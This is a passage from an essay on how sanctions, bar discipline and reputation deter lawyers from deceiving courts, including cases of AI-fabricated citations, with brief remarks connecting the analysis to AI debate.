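Some lawyers have tried a compromise. The defendant tells his story without questions from his lawyer, and she leaves the false parts out of her closing speech. This keeps her from helping with the lie, but it signals to the judge that she thinks her client is lying. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, most courts that had considered this approach by 1986 had rejected it, although some states still permit it.

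Freedman's argument depends on how many clients would confide in their lawyers under his rule and how many of those would then agree not to lie. Nobody has these numbers, and Gillers doubts that anyone could get them. Without them, the case for letting lawyers present testimony they know is perjured looks weak, because such testimony certainly harms accuracy whenever a jury believes it.

### *Nix v. Whiteside*

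In 1977 Emmanual Whiteside stabbed Calvin Love to death during an argument over marijuana in Love's apartment in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. According to his lawyer, Gary Robinson, Whiteside said he was convinced Love had a gun but had not seen one. Robinson told him that a reasonable belief that Love had a gun nearby was enough for self-defence. About a week before the trial, Whiteside changed his account and said he had seen "something metallic" in Love's hand. When Robinson asked why, he answered, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

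Robinson warned Whiteside that if he lied on the stand, Robinson would have to tell the court and would try to withdraw from the case. Whiteside testified that he "knew" Love had a gun, but admitted under cross-examination that he had not seen it. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

Whiteside later argued that Robinson's warning had violated his constitutional right to a lawyer's help. A federal appeals court agreed, but in 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Chief Justice Burger, who had tried to have Freedman disbarred 20 years earlier, wrote the majority opinion. It held that a lawyer who refuses to help a defendant present perjury does not violate that right.

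Burger also endorsed Robinson's threat to reveal the lie. Four justices agreed with the result but thought he had said too much about legal ethics. Justice Brennan described that discussion as "pure discourse without force of law." Justice Blackmun opposed a blanket rule that lawyers must reveal planned perjury, and Justice Stevens warned that an honest witness may remember details late. The decision therefore did not settle how sure a lawyer must be before acting, or what she should do once her client has lied.

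Blackmun doubted that the lie would have helped Whiteside. Other people in the apartment had seen no gun and the police had found none, so the jury might have disbelieved the rest of his testimony and convicted him of first-degree murder. But Whiteside evidently thought the lie was worth telling despite the likelihood of exposure in court. Robinson had his own reasons to refuse, since a lawyer who knowingly helps with perjury risks prosecution and disbarment. He also knew, as the prosecutor did not, that Whiteside had told a different story in private. An AI debater has no separate advocate who knows its private account and could be punished for helping it lie.

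## Court sanctions and bar discipline in practice

The lawyer in *Nix v. Whiteside* could have lost his licence if he had helped his client lie, but very few lawyers are punished that severely. American licensing authorities publicly discipline well under one lawyer in a hundred each year, and their statistics seldom show how many of those lawyers had deceived a court. Judges can act sooner, while the case is still before them. Since 2023 they have confronted hundreds of lawyers who cited nonexistent court decisions generated by AI tools.

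### What a judge can do

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs a document filed in a civil case in a US federal court. By signing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. They also certify that the legal arguments are not frivolous and that the filing's purpose is not to harass or delay. A lawyer who sincerely believed a false claim but made no effort to check it has broken the rule, so Rule 11 covers careless falsehoods that are not perjury. The judge may respond with a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine or an order to pay some of the other side's legal fees.

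A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1927, lets judges charge lawyers personally for the extra costs they cause by dragging out a case "unreasonably and vexatiously." Suppose a lawyer denies having a contract that is in her files, and the other side spends months on motions to get it. She may have to pay the costs of those motions herself, and the statute doesn't allow the judge to charge her client for them.

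Federal judges can also punish bad faith under an inherent power that does not depend on any rule or statute. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the owner of a Louisiana television station to pay his opponent's entire legal bill, almost $1 million. He had tried to put the station beyond the court's reach and then filed false and frivolous papers.

The Court later limited this power in *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017). The Haeger family sued Goodyear after a tyre on their motorhome failed, asked repeatedly for the company's test results, and eventually settled. Months later their lawyer read in a newspaper that Goodyear had disclosed tests in another case showing that the tyre grew unusually hot at motorway speeds. The trial judge ordered Goodyear and its lawyers to pay $2.7 million, the amount the Haegers had spent on the case since Goodyear's first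 dishonest answer. The Supreme Court set the order aside because a compensatory award can cover only the costs the misconduct caused. A judge who also wants to punish must give the accused the protections of a criminal case, including proof beyond reasonable doubt.

This limit weakens deterrence because concealment can go undiscovered. The Haegers learned about the tests by chance. If one in four concealments were discovered, and the party who hid the evidence had to pay only for the harm it caused, its expected penalty would be a quarter of that harm.

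Judges can also fine or jail people for contempt, which means disobeying a court order or obstructing the court's work. Lying under oath is not contempt on its own. In *Ex parte Hudgings* (1919), the Supreme Court reasoned that if it were, a judge who disbelieved a witness could keep him in jail until he gave the testimony the judge wanted.

### Ten years of compulsory sanctions

Until 1983 judges could punish a lawyer under Rule 11 only for a wilful violation, and they rarely did. That year the rule's drafters, worried about frivolous lawsuits, added the duty of reasonable inquiry and required judges to punish any violation they found. Judges usually made the offender pay the other side's fees.

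Lawyers now had a financial reason to accuse each other of violating Rule 11. Disputes about sanctions required their own evidence, hearings and appeals within the original lawsuit. Judges published hundreds of opinions on the rule within about four years.

The rule also discouraged some legitimate claims. A worker who suspects that her employer dismissed her because of her race may need the employer's files to prove it, and she usually cannot get them until she sues. A 1989 task force on Rule 11 in the federal Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, found that judges had sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs much more often than other plaintiffs. The committee responsible for the federal rules later concluded that Rule 11 had affected plaintiffs more than defendants and had caused problems for people with novel arguments. It also thought the rule gave lawyers little reason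 to drop a claim once they discovered it was wrong, and may have discouraged them from doing so.

A large majority of federal judges nevertheless told the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, that they wanted to keep the 1983 rule, but the committee changed it. Since 1993 sanctions have been discretionary, and fines normally go to the court instead of the opponent. A party who wants sanctions must also send the motion to the other side at least 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged document in that time, the party cannot file the motion.

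Justice Scalia objected that lawyers could now file reckless papers and, if anyone complained, "retreat without penalty." He was right that lawyers can often escape punishment by withdrawing a false claim after an opponent spots it. But a claim withdrawn within three weeks is unlikely to mislead anyone at trial, and the old rule gave lawyers less reason to withdraw a claim. Congress similarly let some witnesses escape a perjury charge by correcting their testimony. The three-week waiting period also does not apply when the judge raises the problem, so lawyers cannot count on having that time to withdraw.

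Nobody measured whether lawyers deceived courts less often between 1983 and 1993, so the episode is better evidence of the drawbacks of severe penalties than of their benefits. The drawbacks were serious partly because the rule punished weak claims as well as dishonest ones, which gave lawyers with honest but uncertain cases good reason to fear it.

### From complaint to disbarment

Only a licensing authority can stop a lawyer from practising anywhere in a state, and the process usually begins with a complaint. The Washington State Bar Association's *2025 Snapshot > WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* describes the steps in that state. Staff review each complaint, dismiss many and investigate others. A review committee must approve any charges they want to bring. A hearing officer then hears the evidence, a disciplinary board reviews the record, and the state supreme court conducts the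 final review. A lawyer who has done something minor may get a private advisory letter, or may sign a contract and have the complaint dismissed after completing its terms.

Very few complaints reach the end of this process. Washington opened 2,228 in 2025 but filed only 27 public formal complaints and held nine hearings. The table combines Washington's figures with those from the Illinois disciplinary commission's (ARDC) *2025 Annual Report Highlights* and the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The California figures cover the year to June 2025, and the Illinois discipline figures count sanctions by the state supreme court.

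| State | Complaints or cases opened | Lawyers disciplined | Disbarred |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 21,205 | 154 | 69 |
| Illinois | 5,586 | 63 | 11 |
| Washington | 2,228 | 45 | 7 |

Illinois sanctioned about one in 1,500 of its almost 97,000 registered lawyers. Washington disciplined about one in 900. The national rate was higher in 2018, when the American Bar Association counted 2,872 publicly disciplined lawyers, or about one in 400.

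These rates do not show how risky it is to deceive a court, because nobody knows how many lawyers do it. The reports also do not separate deception of courts from other offences. In Illinois, 65% of disciplinary prosecutions involved dishonesty, deceit or intentional misrepresentation, but those include cases against lawyers who lied to their own clients.

Complaints are a poor way to find lies told to judges. Clients and former clients made half of the complaints in Illinois, and the most common allegations were neglect, incompetence and poor communication. A client whose lawyer won by misleading the judge has no reason to complain, which leaves the opponent or the judge to report the lie, if either notices.

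In California, lawyers whom a judge has sanctioned usually receive no further discipline, even when the sanction is reported. Lawyers and courts must both report most sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar. Over the six years to June 2025, the State Bar received 1,227 reports of court sanctions, some of which may describe the same event, and closed 75 such cases with discipline. Many of the sanctions were probably for delay or disobedience, so the figures do not measure how often the State Bar disciplines lawyers for lying. The process is also slow. Cases that reached California's disciplinary court in the latest year had taken an average of 757 days to get there.

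### Which lawyers face discipline

Solo practitioners made up 60% of the lawyers sanctioned in Illinois in 2025, but only 24% of the state's lawyers in private practice. The gap looks smaller in California, where a State Bar study published in the 2025 fiscal year found only slightly higher investigation rates among solo practitioners, lawyers employed by companies, and lawyers at smaller firms.

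The two findings may be compatible, because Illinois counted sanctions and California counted investigations. Solo practitioners could be investigated about as often as other lawyers and still do worse afterwards. The California study found that lawyers who hired someone to represent them were less likely to be disciplined and received milder penalties. In Illinois, ARDC reports that 46% of the accused lawyers represented themselves. Solo practitioners also manage clients' money and deadlines without colleagues to catch mistakes, which exposes them to charges that have nothing to do with honesty in court. Their share of sanctions is therefore weak evidence that they lie more than lawyers at large firms.

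### Prosecutors

Witnesses are immune from lawsuits over their testimony, and prosecutors have a similar protection. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors are immune from suits for damages over how they present the state's case, even if they knowingly use false testimony. The Court feared that the threat of lawsuits would distort prosecutors' decisions. It also said the public would still be protected because prosecutors could face criminal charges and professional discipline.

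Suing the prosecutor's office is difficult too. John Thompson spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana. Prosecutors had also convicted him of a robbery after withholding a laboratory report that showed the robber's blood type was different from his. A jury awarded Thompson $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award 5–4 in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011). The majority held that his case alone did not prove that the office had failed to train its staff properly.

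In a 2020 report, *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, the National Registry of Exonerations examined 2,400 exonerations in the United States since 1989. It found misconduct by prosecutors in about 30% of them. Prosecutors faced discipline in only 4% of those cases, compared with 19% for police officers in cases of police misconduct. By the time a court clears an innocent person, the prosecutor may have retired or changed jobs, memories may have faded, and records may have been lost.

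The prosecution of Michael Morton shows how late and light a penalty can be. Morton spent almost 25 years in a Texas prison for his wife's murder before DNA evidence cleared him in 2011. The prosecutor, Ken Anderson, had told the trial judge that he had no evidence favourable to Morton, but the file contained a report that Morton's three-year-old son had described the attack and said that his father was not home. Anderson had since become a judge. In 2013 he accepted a ten-day jail sentence for contempt and gave up his law licence.

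California has a separate category for courts' reports of misconduct by prosecutors, and its State Bar received none in the six years to June 2025. The bar can also learn of such misconduct from other sources, including news reports and appeal decisions. Still, a reporting channel that no court used for six years is unlikely to deter a prosecutor from hiding a document.

If formal penalties were the main reason lawyers are honest, prosecutors should be less honest than other lawyers. The registry's figures fit that prediction but cannot confirm it, because they cover only convictions that were later overturned. No comparable registry exists for deception by defence lawyers or by lawyers in civil cases.

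### Citations that AI tools invented

Most deception in court is hard to count, but a citation to a nonexistent case is easy to identify by looking it up. Since 2023, such citations have given researchers an unusually visible record of lawyers' false statements and judges' responses.

The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, reports that the lawyers stood by the decisions when the airline and the judge questioned them. They also submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had produced too. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, and punished their refusal to correct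 the record as well as the original mistake.

The leading English case is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). A barrister representing a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist, and a judge ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI. The High Court concluded that she had either used it or included the fake citations deliberately, and that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. It did not start them, partly because she was very junior, but it referred her to her regulator.

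Some later penalties have been much larger. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon woman sued her brothers for $12 million in a dispute over the family winery, and her side's briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that her lawyers offered to file a correction if the defendants pursued sanctions, but did not explain the errors. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, the lead lawyer also tried to hide the problem by removing the false material and refiling his argument. The judge, who thought the client shared responsibility, permanently dismissed her lawsuit, and the two lawyers had to pay about $110,000 in fines and fees.

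ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes the Oregon total as probably the largest connected to one lawyer's misuse of AI, and also records a $30,000 fine by the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court. In February 2026 a New York judge entered judgment against a company because its lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an expert called the $31,150 the highest such figure in Canada. The European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of errors, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026).

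Most lawyers who file fake citations pay far less than those in the Oregon and Sixth Circuit cases. ComplexDiscovery counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions for the first quarter of 2026, and those cases made up about 96% of it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 220 federal cases in the same three months. Even if the dollar total is incomplete, a typical case must have ended with a small fine, a warning or another nonmonetary penalty.

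### Whether the sanctions worked

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 1,455 cases from around the world in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November. If sanctions deter lawyers, it may seem strange that so many cases followed the publicity about *Mata*.

But far more people were using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. If AI use grows tenfold and fake citations grow fivefold, the average user has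 become more careful even though the count has risen.

Detection has also improved. Courts and opponents now know what to look for, and software can check a list of citations automatically. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. It adds that the known cases include only people who were caught and whose judge wrote about it.

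The number of new cases has since started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The later figures may rise as more decisions are found. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools, which would have reduced fake citations even without sanctions. So neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall is good evidence of whether sanctions work.

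UNC Law Library attributes about 60% of American AI hallucination incidents to people who represent themselves and 40% to lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in the United Kingdom as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Only lawyers have a licence to lose, but these figures cannot isolate the effect of professional discipline. People without lawyers also lack legal training and access to expensive databases, and nobody knows how many documents each group filed with the help of AI.

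Repeat offenders raise more doubt about deterrence. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found five lawyers who appeared in more than one, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. In April 2026 a judge fined a New Jersey lawyer $5,000 for his second offence, although the lawyer had asked for a penalty of $950, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026). These lawyers may be unusual, though, and some may have filed their later documents before being punished for the first. About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and she suggests that overwork and lack of support explain many of the mistakes.

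Most of these lawyers were careless and did not intend to deceive anyone. Knowingly citing a fake case would be foolish, because an opponent can expose it in minutes and it adds little to the chance of winning. In both *Mata* and *Couvrette*, the opposing lawyers challenged the citations before any judge relied on them. Exaggerating what a real case decided would be a better way to mislead a court, since the judge would have to read the case to notice. The record of fake citations is therefore better evidence of whether penalties make lawyers check their work than of whether penalties stop them lying.

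Some lawyers in these cases lied deliberately, but often after the mistake had come to light. The lawyers in *Mata* defended decisions they had never found, and the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* tried to cover up the error. A lawyer in Georgia first denied using AI and then claimed not to have understood which cases the judge was asking about, which led to an $8,000 sanction, according to Mealey's *Judge Imposes $8,000 Sanction Against Attorney For Use Of AI* (2026). Fear of punishment may have encouraged these lies, because a lawyer who expects a fine for a mistake has a reason to hide it. Judges can reduce that temptation by treating prompt admissions leniently and punishing a cover-up more severely than the original error.

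## Reputation: lawyers who return to the same courts

Licensing authorities discipline few lawyers for deceiving courts, and often take years to do it, but a judge who catches a lawyer in a half-truth can stop trusting her the same day. In theory, this gives lawyers who return to the same courts a strong reason to be honest. The evidence is weaker, because the main studies measure whether lawyers cooperate and settle rather than whether they tell the truth. In 2025 and 2026, many federal judges stopped trusting lawyers from the US Department of Justice, but it is unclear whether this made the Department more honest.

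### Why opponents hide information

Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, begin with a lawsuit without lawyers. Able and Baker disagree about how to divide $100, and each has some information that would help the other. Before the judge decides, each hands over a sealed envelope, in which he can include everything relevant or leave out the unfavourable parts. If Baker leaves things out, Able must spend $15 to force him to reveal some of what he withheld, and will never get all of it.

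| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | $50 each | Able $15, Baker $70 |
| **Able hides** | Able $70, Baker $15 | $35 each |

If both disclose, the judge splits the money equally. If both hide, the judge still splits it equally, but each has spent $15. If only Baker hides, the judge sees more of Able's weaknesses than of Baker's and awards Baker $70. Able gets $30 but has already spent $15.

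Able does better by hiding, whether Baker hides ($35 rather than $15) or not ($70 rather than $50). The same is true for Baker, so both hide and get $35 each, although they could have had $50 each by not hiding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The parties could sign a contract to disclose everything, but it would be hard to enforce. Able may be sure that Baker is holding something back but be unable to prove it to a judge, who knows less than either of them about what is in Baker's files. A court rule requiring full disclosure would have the same weakness.

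A lawsuit also involves many exchanges, so Able could punish Baker for hiding something in March by hiding something in April. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that this helps much. Both parties can see roughly when the case will end, and neither has a reason to cooperate in the last exchange. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the exchange before it, and so on back to the beginning. Retaliation also requires each side to recognise what the other did, and either can easily mistake hard bargaining for cheating.

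The model is about omissions more than lies, and it doesn't fit every case. A defendant who earns interest on the disputed money may prefer a long fight to any settlement. The dilemma also exists only because disclosure saves money that both sides can share. If one side's gain were exactly the other's loss, as in the basic version of AI debate, the opponents would have nothing to gain from agreeing to be open.

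### Hiring someone with a reputation to lose

Able and Baker will probably never sue each other again, but their lawyers may meet many times. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that these repeated meetings can solve the clients' problem. Suppose some lawyers are known for disclosing what they should. Able hires one and tells Baker. If Baker hires one too, both can expect $50. If he hires a fighter, Able can switch to a fighter before the case begins and lose nothing by trying. Baker would have no reason to believe Able's promise to disclose on its own, but he can believe it when it comes through a lawyer who would lose business by breaking it.

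Reputation keeps a lawyer honest only if someone observes what she does, but unlike court sanctions, it doesn't require proof. An opponent who knows that a lawyer hid a document but can't prove it has little chance of getting her fined. The opponent can still refuse to trust her in the next case. However, an honest lawyer can lose trust because of a mistaken suspicion, with no hearing at which to answer it.

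News of a lawyer's conduct must also reach people who might later hire or face her. This is more likely in a small town or a narrow specialty than among the thousands of commercial litigators in a large city. Gilson and Mnookin describe cooperation among some leading family lawyers in California, whereas commercial litigators have a reputation for becoming more combative.

Finally, a lawyer's future work must be worth more to her than what she could gain by cheating now. A client with a lot at stake may offer her enough to make cheating worthwhile. Opposing lawyers may also have interests that neither client shares, since both earn more from a long fight if they bill by the hour.

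### A worked example

Suppose a lie would raise a client's expected award by $200,000, and the lawyer's fee is a third of that, or about $67,000. Being believed by judges and opponents is worth $100,000 a year to her. She values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, the year after at 0.9 of that, and so on. Losing their trust for good would therefore cost her

**$100,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $900,000**

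If the chance of exposure is 30%, her expected loss (the term R in the inequality for when a lie pays) is $270,000, about four times what she would gain. Her client would keep about $133,000 after the fee and has no reputation in court to lose, so he might want her to lie. But she would do better to refuse even if he offered her the whole $200,000.

Her answer depends heavily on her circumstances:

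| Change to the example | Expected loss | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $270,000 | No |
| She retires after three more years | $73,000 | No, but only just |
| She retires after two more years | $51,000 | Yes |
| She never returns to these courts | $0 | Yes |
| The chance of exposure is 5% | $45,000 | Yes |
| Losing trust costs her only a quarter as much, because few people hear | $67,500 | About even |

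Reputation protects courts better in routine cases than in the largest case of a lawyer's career. If the lie were worth $1 million to the client, her one-third share would be $333,000, more than she could expect to lose. These figures leave out fines, discipline and conscience, any of which might still stop her.

A law firm can outlast its lawyers, so a retiring partner's colleagues have good reason to stop her from lying. Gilson and Mnookin give a similar reason for thinking that firms may maintain reputations better than individuals do. But everyone in a firm shares its reputation, so a partner who is about to leave can gain from a lie while her colleagues suffer most of the harm.

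### Tests of the theory

*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) tested part of this account on students at Harvard Law School. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and one followed whatever mixture of moves the student specified. Two students with cooperative agents earned $5 each, and two with uncooperative agents earned $3 each. When a cooperative agent faced an uncooperative one, the student with the uncooperative agent earned $7 and the other student earned $1.

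Forty students chose an agent and could not switch. Another 46 played with the extra step that Gilson and Mnookin had proposed, which let anyone who chose the cooperative agent switch if they faced a different kind. In the first group, 17.5% chose the cooperative agent, compared with 76.1% in the second. The share of cooperative moves was 39% in the first group and 80.4% in the second.

The difference is large, but the agents were fixed rules with no careers to protect. The experiment shows that clients will hire cooperative lawyers if it is safe to do so, but leaves open whether reputation keeps real lawyers cooperative when cheating would benefit them. The students also showed no attachment to openness for its own sake. Nine of them chose the cooperative agent and met a different kind, and all nine switched when given the chance. Croson and Mnookin acknowledge that their conditions were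 demanding. Every student knew exactly how each agent would behave, and could switch agents at no cost before play began but not afterwards.

Evidence from real lawsuits is mixed. Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, found that federal civil cases ended sooner and were more likely to settle when the opposing lawyers faced each other repeatedly. This fits the theory, although lawyers who know each other may also settle quickly because they can predict each other's arguments.

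Uribe, Sytch and Kim (2020) found something close to the opposite in *When Friends Become Foes*, a study of more than 20,000 outside lawyers hired by companies. Lawyers who had once worked together tended to fight harder when they later met as opponents, apparently because they needed to convince their clients of their loyalty. Both results can be true, since working on the same side is different from meeting as opponents. But the second shows that a lawyer has a reputation with clients as well as with other lawyers, and that clients may reward aggression.

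Neither study measured honesty. Two lawyers could settle a case quickly after misleading each other, or fight bitterly without saying anything false.

### The Solicitor General

A lawyer's reputation matters more with judges than with opponents, because judges decide cases and see the same lawyers for years. The clearest example of such a lawyer is the US Solicitor General, whose office represents the federal government in the Supreme Court and appears there far more often than any private lawyer. Misleading the justices once could damage the office's position in dozens of later cases.

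The office sometimes tells the Court that the government should not have won in the lower court, which lawyers call confessing error. This gives up a victory, and it may make the justices more willing to believe the office the next time it defends one. But the office may give up little if it confesses error only in cases it expects to lose or cares little about, so the practice is limited evidence that reputation makes the office honest.

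A false statement can also be harder to catch when it comes from a trusted lawyer. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court relied on the government's assurance that immigrants who won their cases after being deported could get help to return. The opposing lawyers could not easily check this, because it described the government's own practice. In 2012, three years after the decision and only after immigrant groups had sued for internal emails on the subject, the Solicitor General's office wrote to the Court that the process had not been as reliable as its brief implied.

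### How judges lost trust in the Justice Department

Lower courts have traditionally trusted the rest of the federal government in a similar way. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes the "presumption of regularity", which private litigants don't get, as an assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. For example, a judge normally accepts an agency's explanation for a decision unless the other side has clear evidence against it.

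Many judges have refused to apply the presumption since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, judges across the country began openly questioning the government's facts and motives after only about two and a half months. Some of them were Trump appointees. One judge wrote, "Trust that had been earned over generations has been lost in weeks."

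Just Security, an online law journal, keeps a running count of these cases. The 2025 figures below come from Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). Ryan Goodman, the journal's co-editor, gave the 2026 figures in an interview on Conversations with Bill Kristol, *The Trump Administration, the Supreme Court, and the Rule of Law* (2026).

| Date | Cases in which judges found noncompliance with court orders | Cases in which judges distrusted the government's information |
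|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 16 | over 35 |
| November 2025 | 26 | over 60 |
| July 2026 | 34 | over 90 |

Goodman's July figures exclude more than 700 cases of noncompliance in petitions by detained immigrants, which Just Security counts separately. In its own count in May 2026, the Associated Press found violations of court orders in at least 31 lawsuits, plus more than 250 violations in individual immigration petitions.

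More than a third of the entries on distrust in the November edition concern hidden or retaliatory motives, such as punishing a law firm for its clients, and a judge can find a bad motive without finding that a lawyer lied. The totals are also cumulative, so they can only rise. Goodman (2026) reports in *Milestone Crossed* that opponents had filed 1,000 cases against the administration's policies by November 2026. The lists do not cover exactly the same cases or dates, but they suggest that judges expressed distrust in roughly one case in ten. No matching count exists for earlier administrations, but former judges and scholars told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that federal courts had rarely discussed the presumption before.

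Some individual rulings are severe. In May 2026 Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee in Rhode Island, blocked a subpoena for the records of transgender children treated at a hospital. She found that Department lawyers had withheld information and misrepresented facts, such as by falsely claiming that the hospital had not communicated with them. She wrote that the Department had "proven unworthy of this trust at every point in this case" and referred its lawyers for possible discipline.

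### What judges ask for instead of trust

In New Jersey, Judge Christine O'Hearn had ordered immigration officers to release a man, but they moved him to another facility. ProPublica reports that she would no longer accept the government's statements of fact unless they came "under oath by an individual with personal knowledge." A lawyer's assurance depends on the lawyer's reputation, and once the government's lawyers had lost theirs, O'Hearn wanted a witness who could be prosecuted for perjury.

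Other judges have looked for ways to make particular people responsible or to give themselves time to check. Hutzler's *‘Furious’ judges are tired of assuming Trump administration’s good faith* describes a dispute over a public golf course in Washington. The Department had said that the renovation was only being planned, but the administration then cut down hundreds of trees. Judge Ana Reyes demanded to know which lawyers were signing the filings. Judge Paula Xinis, in another case, ordered the government to give 30 days' notice before activating a portal that would publish lists of citizens, which might be used to remove voters from the rolls.

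Distrust has routine consequences as well. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* reports that judges have let opponents demand internal documents that would once have been off limits, and have been less willing to extend the government's deadlines. After the administration said it was laying off Education Department staff for efficiency, a judge compared this with officials' public statements about closing the department and ordered the government to hand over more evidence of its reasons. A judge who finds that the stated reason for a policy was false can sometimes strike the policy down on that ground alone.

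The Department rejects the criticism. A spokesperson, Kiersten Pels, told ProPublica that it "stands firmly behind the professionalism and good faith of its attorneys." She pointed out that a chief judge had overruled one of the earliest critical decisions, by Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui, and said that Faruqui had a history of editorialising from the bench. The Department also tried unsuccessfully to have Reyes removed from the golf course case, accusing her of "histrionics."

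### Other explanations for the distrust

Many experienced lawyers have left the Department, and those who remain may be making more mistakes. ProPublica found government filings with wrong dates and citations to cases that did not exist. One filing claimed that a detainee had been convicted of possessing marijuana in 2009, when he would have been four years old. This was probably a mistake rather than a lie, because it is so easy to disprove. Goodman also attributes some of the noncompliance to understaffing, or to lawyers not passing court orders on to the officials who had to obey them.

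Staff losses explain the careless errors better than they explain the violations that judges have described as wilful, and they do not explain false reasons for a policy. But overwork and dishonesty can be hard to tell apart, since a lawyer with too many cases is more likely to repeat what an official tells her without checking it.

Politics may also affect whom judges believe. About half of the cases ProPublica identified came from a few districts, including Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where many challenges to the administration begin and Democratic presidents appointed many of the judges. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told ProPublica that the dispute looks more like a "political conflict" between two branches of government than ordinary litigation. Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump and George W. Bush appointees have made some of the harshest findings.

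Berger and Gaeta (2025), in *The Department of Justice’s Broken Accountability System*, argue that the administration dismantled the Department's internal checks on abuses of power. If so, judges' earlier trust in the Department's lawyers may have rested on those checks as much as on the lawyers' concern for their reputation. Reason's *Courts say the Trump administration is shredding the 'presumption of regularity.'* (2026) argues instead that the Department never deserved extra trust. On that view, judges have learned only that they had been checking government lawyers too little, not that the lawyers became less honest.

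### Who pays for lost trust

Judges reacted as the theory predicts an audience will, by noticing false statements, citing one another's findings, and making it harder for the Department to win by assertion. Mitch Bernard, a lawyer at an environmental group that often faces the Department in court, expects the government to lose more cases as a result. Goodman says it already loses about two thirds of these cases in the district courts, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of distrust, because judges who trusted the Department might still have found many of the policies unlawful.

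Reputation worked much less well as a deterrent. The Department had more trust to lose than almost any other litigant, and its conduct still lost it that trust within months. The worked example suggests why. Like the lawyer who is about to retire, the people who choose the government's strategy will leave within a few years, and their successors will bear part of the harm from distrust. They may also care more about carrying out a policy now than about being believed later. Fogel told Hutzler that within the administration "no one's going to get in trouble" for cutting corners. Just Security's list even includes a lawyer whom the Department placed on leave for complying with his duty of candor.

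An advocate can also lose a judge's trust and still keep a quick gain. If officials deport someone before a judge learns that the officials' account was false, the judge can distrust them afterwards, but the person is already abroad. Judge James Boasberg spent more than a year pursuing contempt proceedings over one set of deportation flights.

The government may also win on appeal after losing a lower court's trust. The Supreme Court has repeatedly let policies continue while lawsuits against them proceed. But in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the president's power to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, Solicitor General John Sauer asked the justices to apply the presumption of regularity to the president's reasons, and Chief Justice Roberts replied for the majority that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free." Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection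 of the “Presumption of Regularity”* reads this as a signal that lower courts may check whether stated reasons are false. It acknowledges that the Court may only have set a high standard for removing a Federal Reserve governor. Justice Thomas would have presumed that the president's reasons were valid.

Lost trust also punishes honest lawyers. O'Hearn's demand for sworn statements applies to every government lawyer who appears before her, including those who have always told her the truth. An honest lawyer gains little by being careful if judges will discount what she says anyway, and she may decide to leave. Eight of the ten litigators Bernard's organisation hired in the past year came from the Department. If the lawyers who care most about being believed are the most likely to leave, distrust could leave the Department with fewer of the people its reputation depended on.

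## What theories of adversarial truth-finding assume about lying

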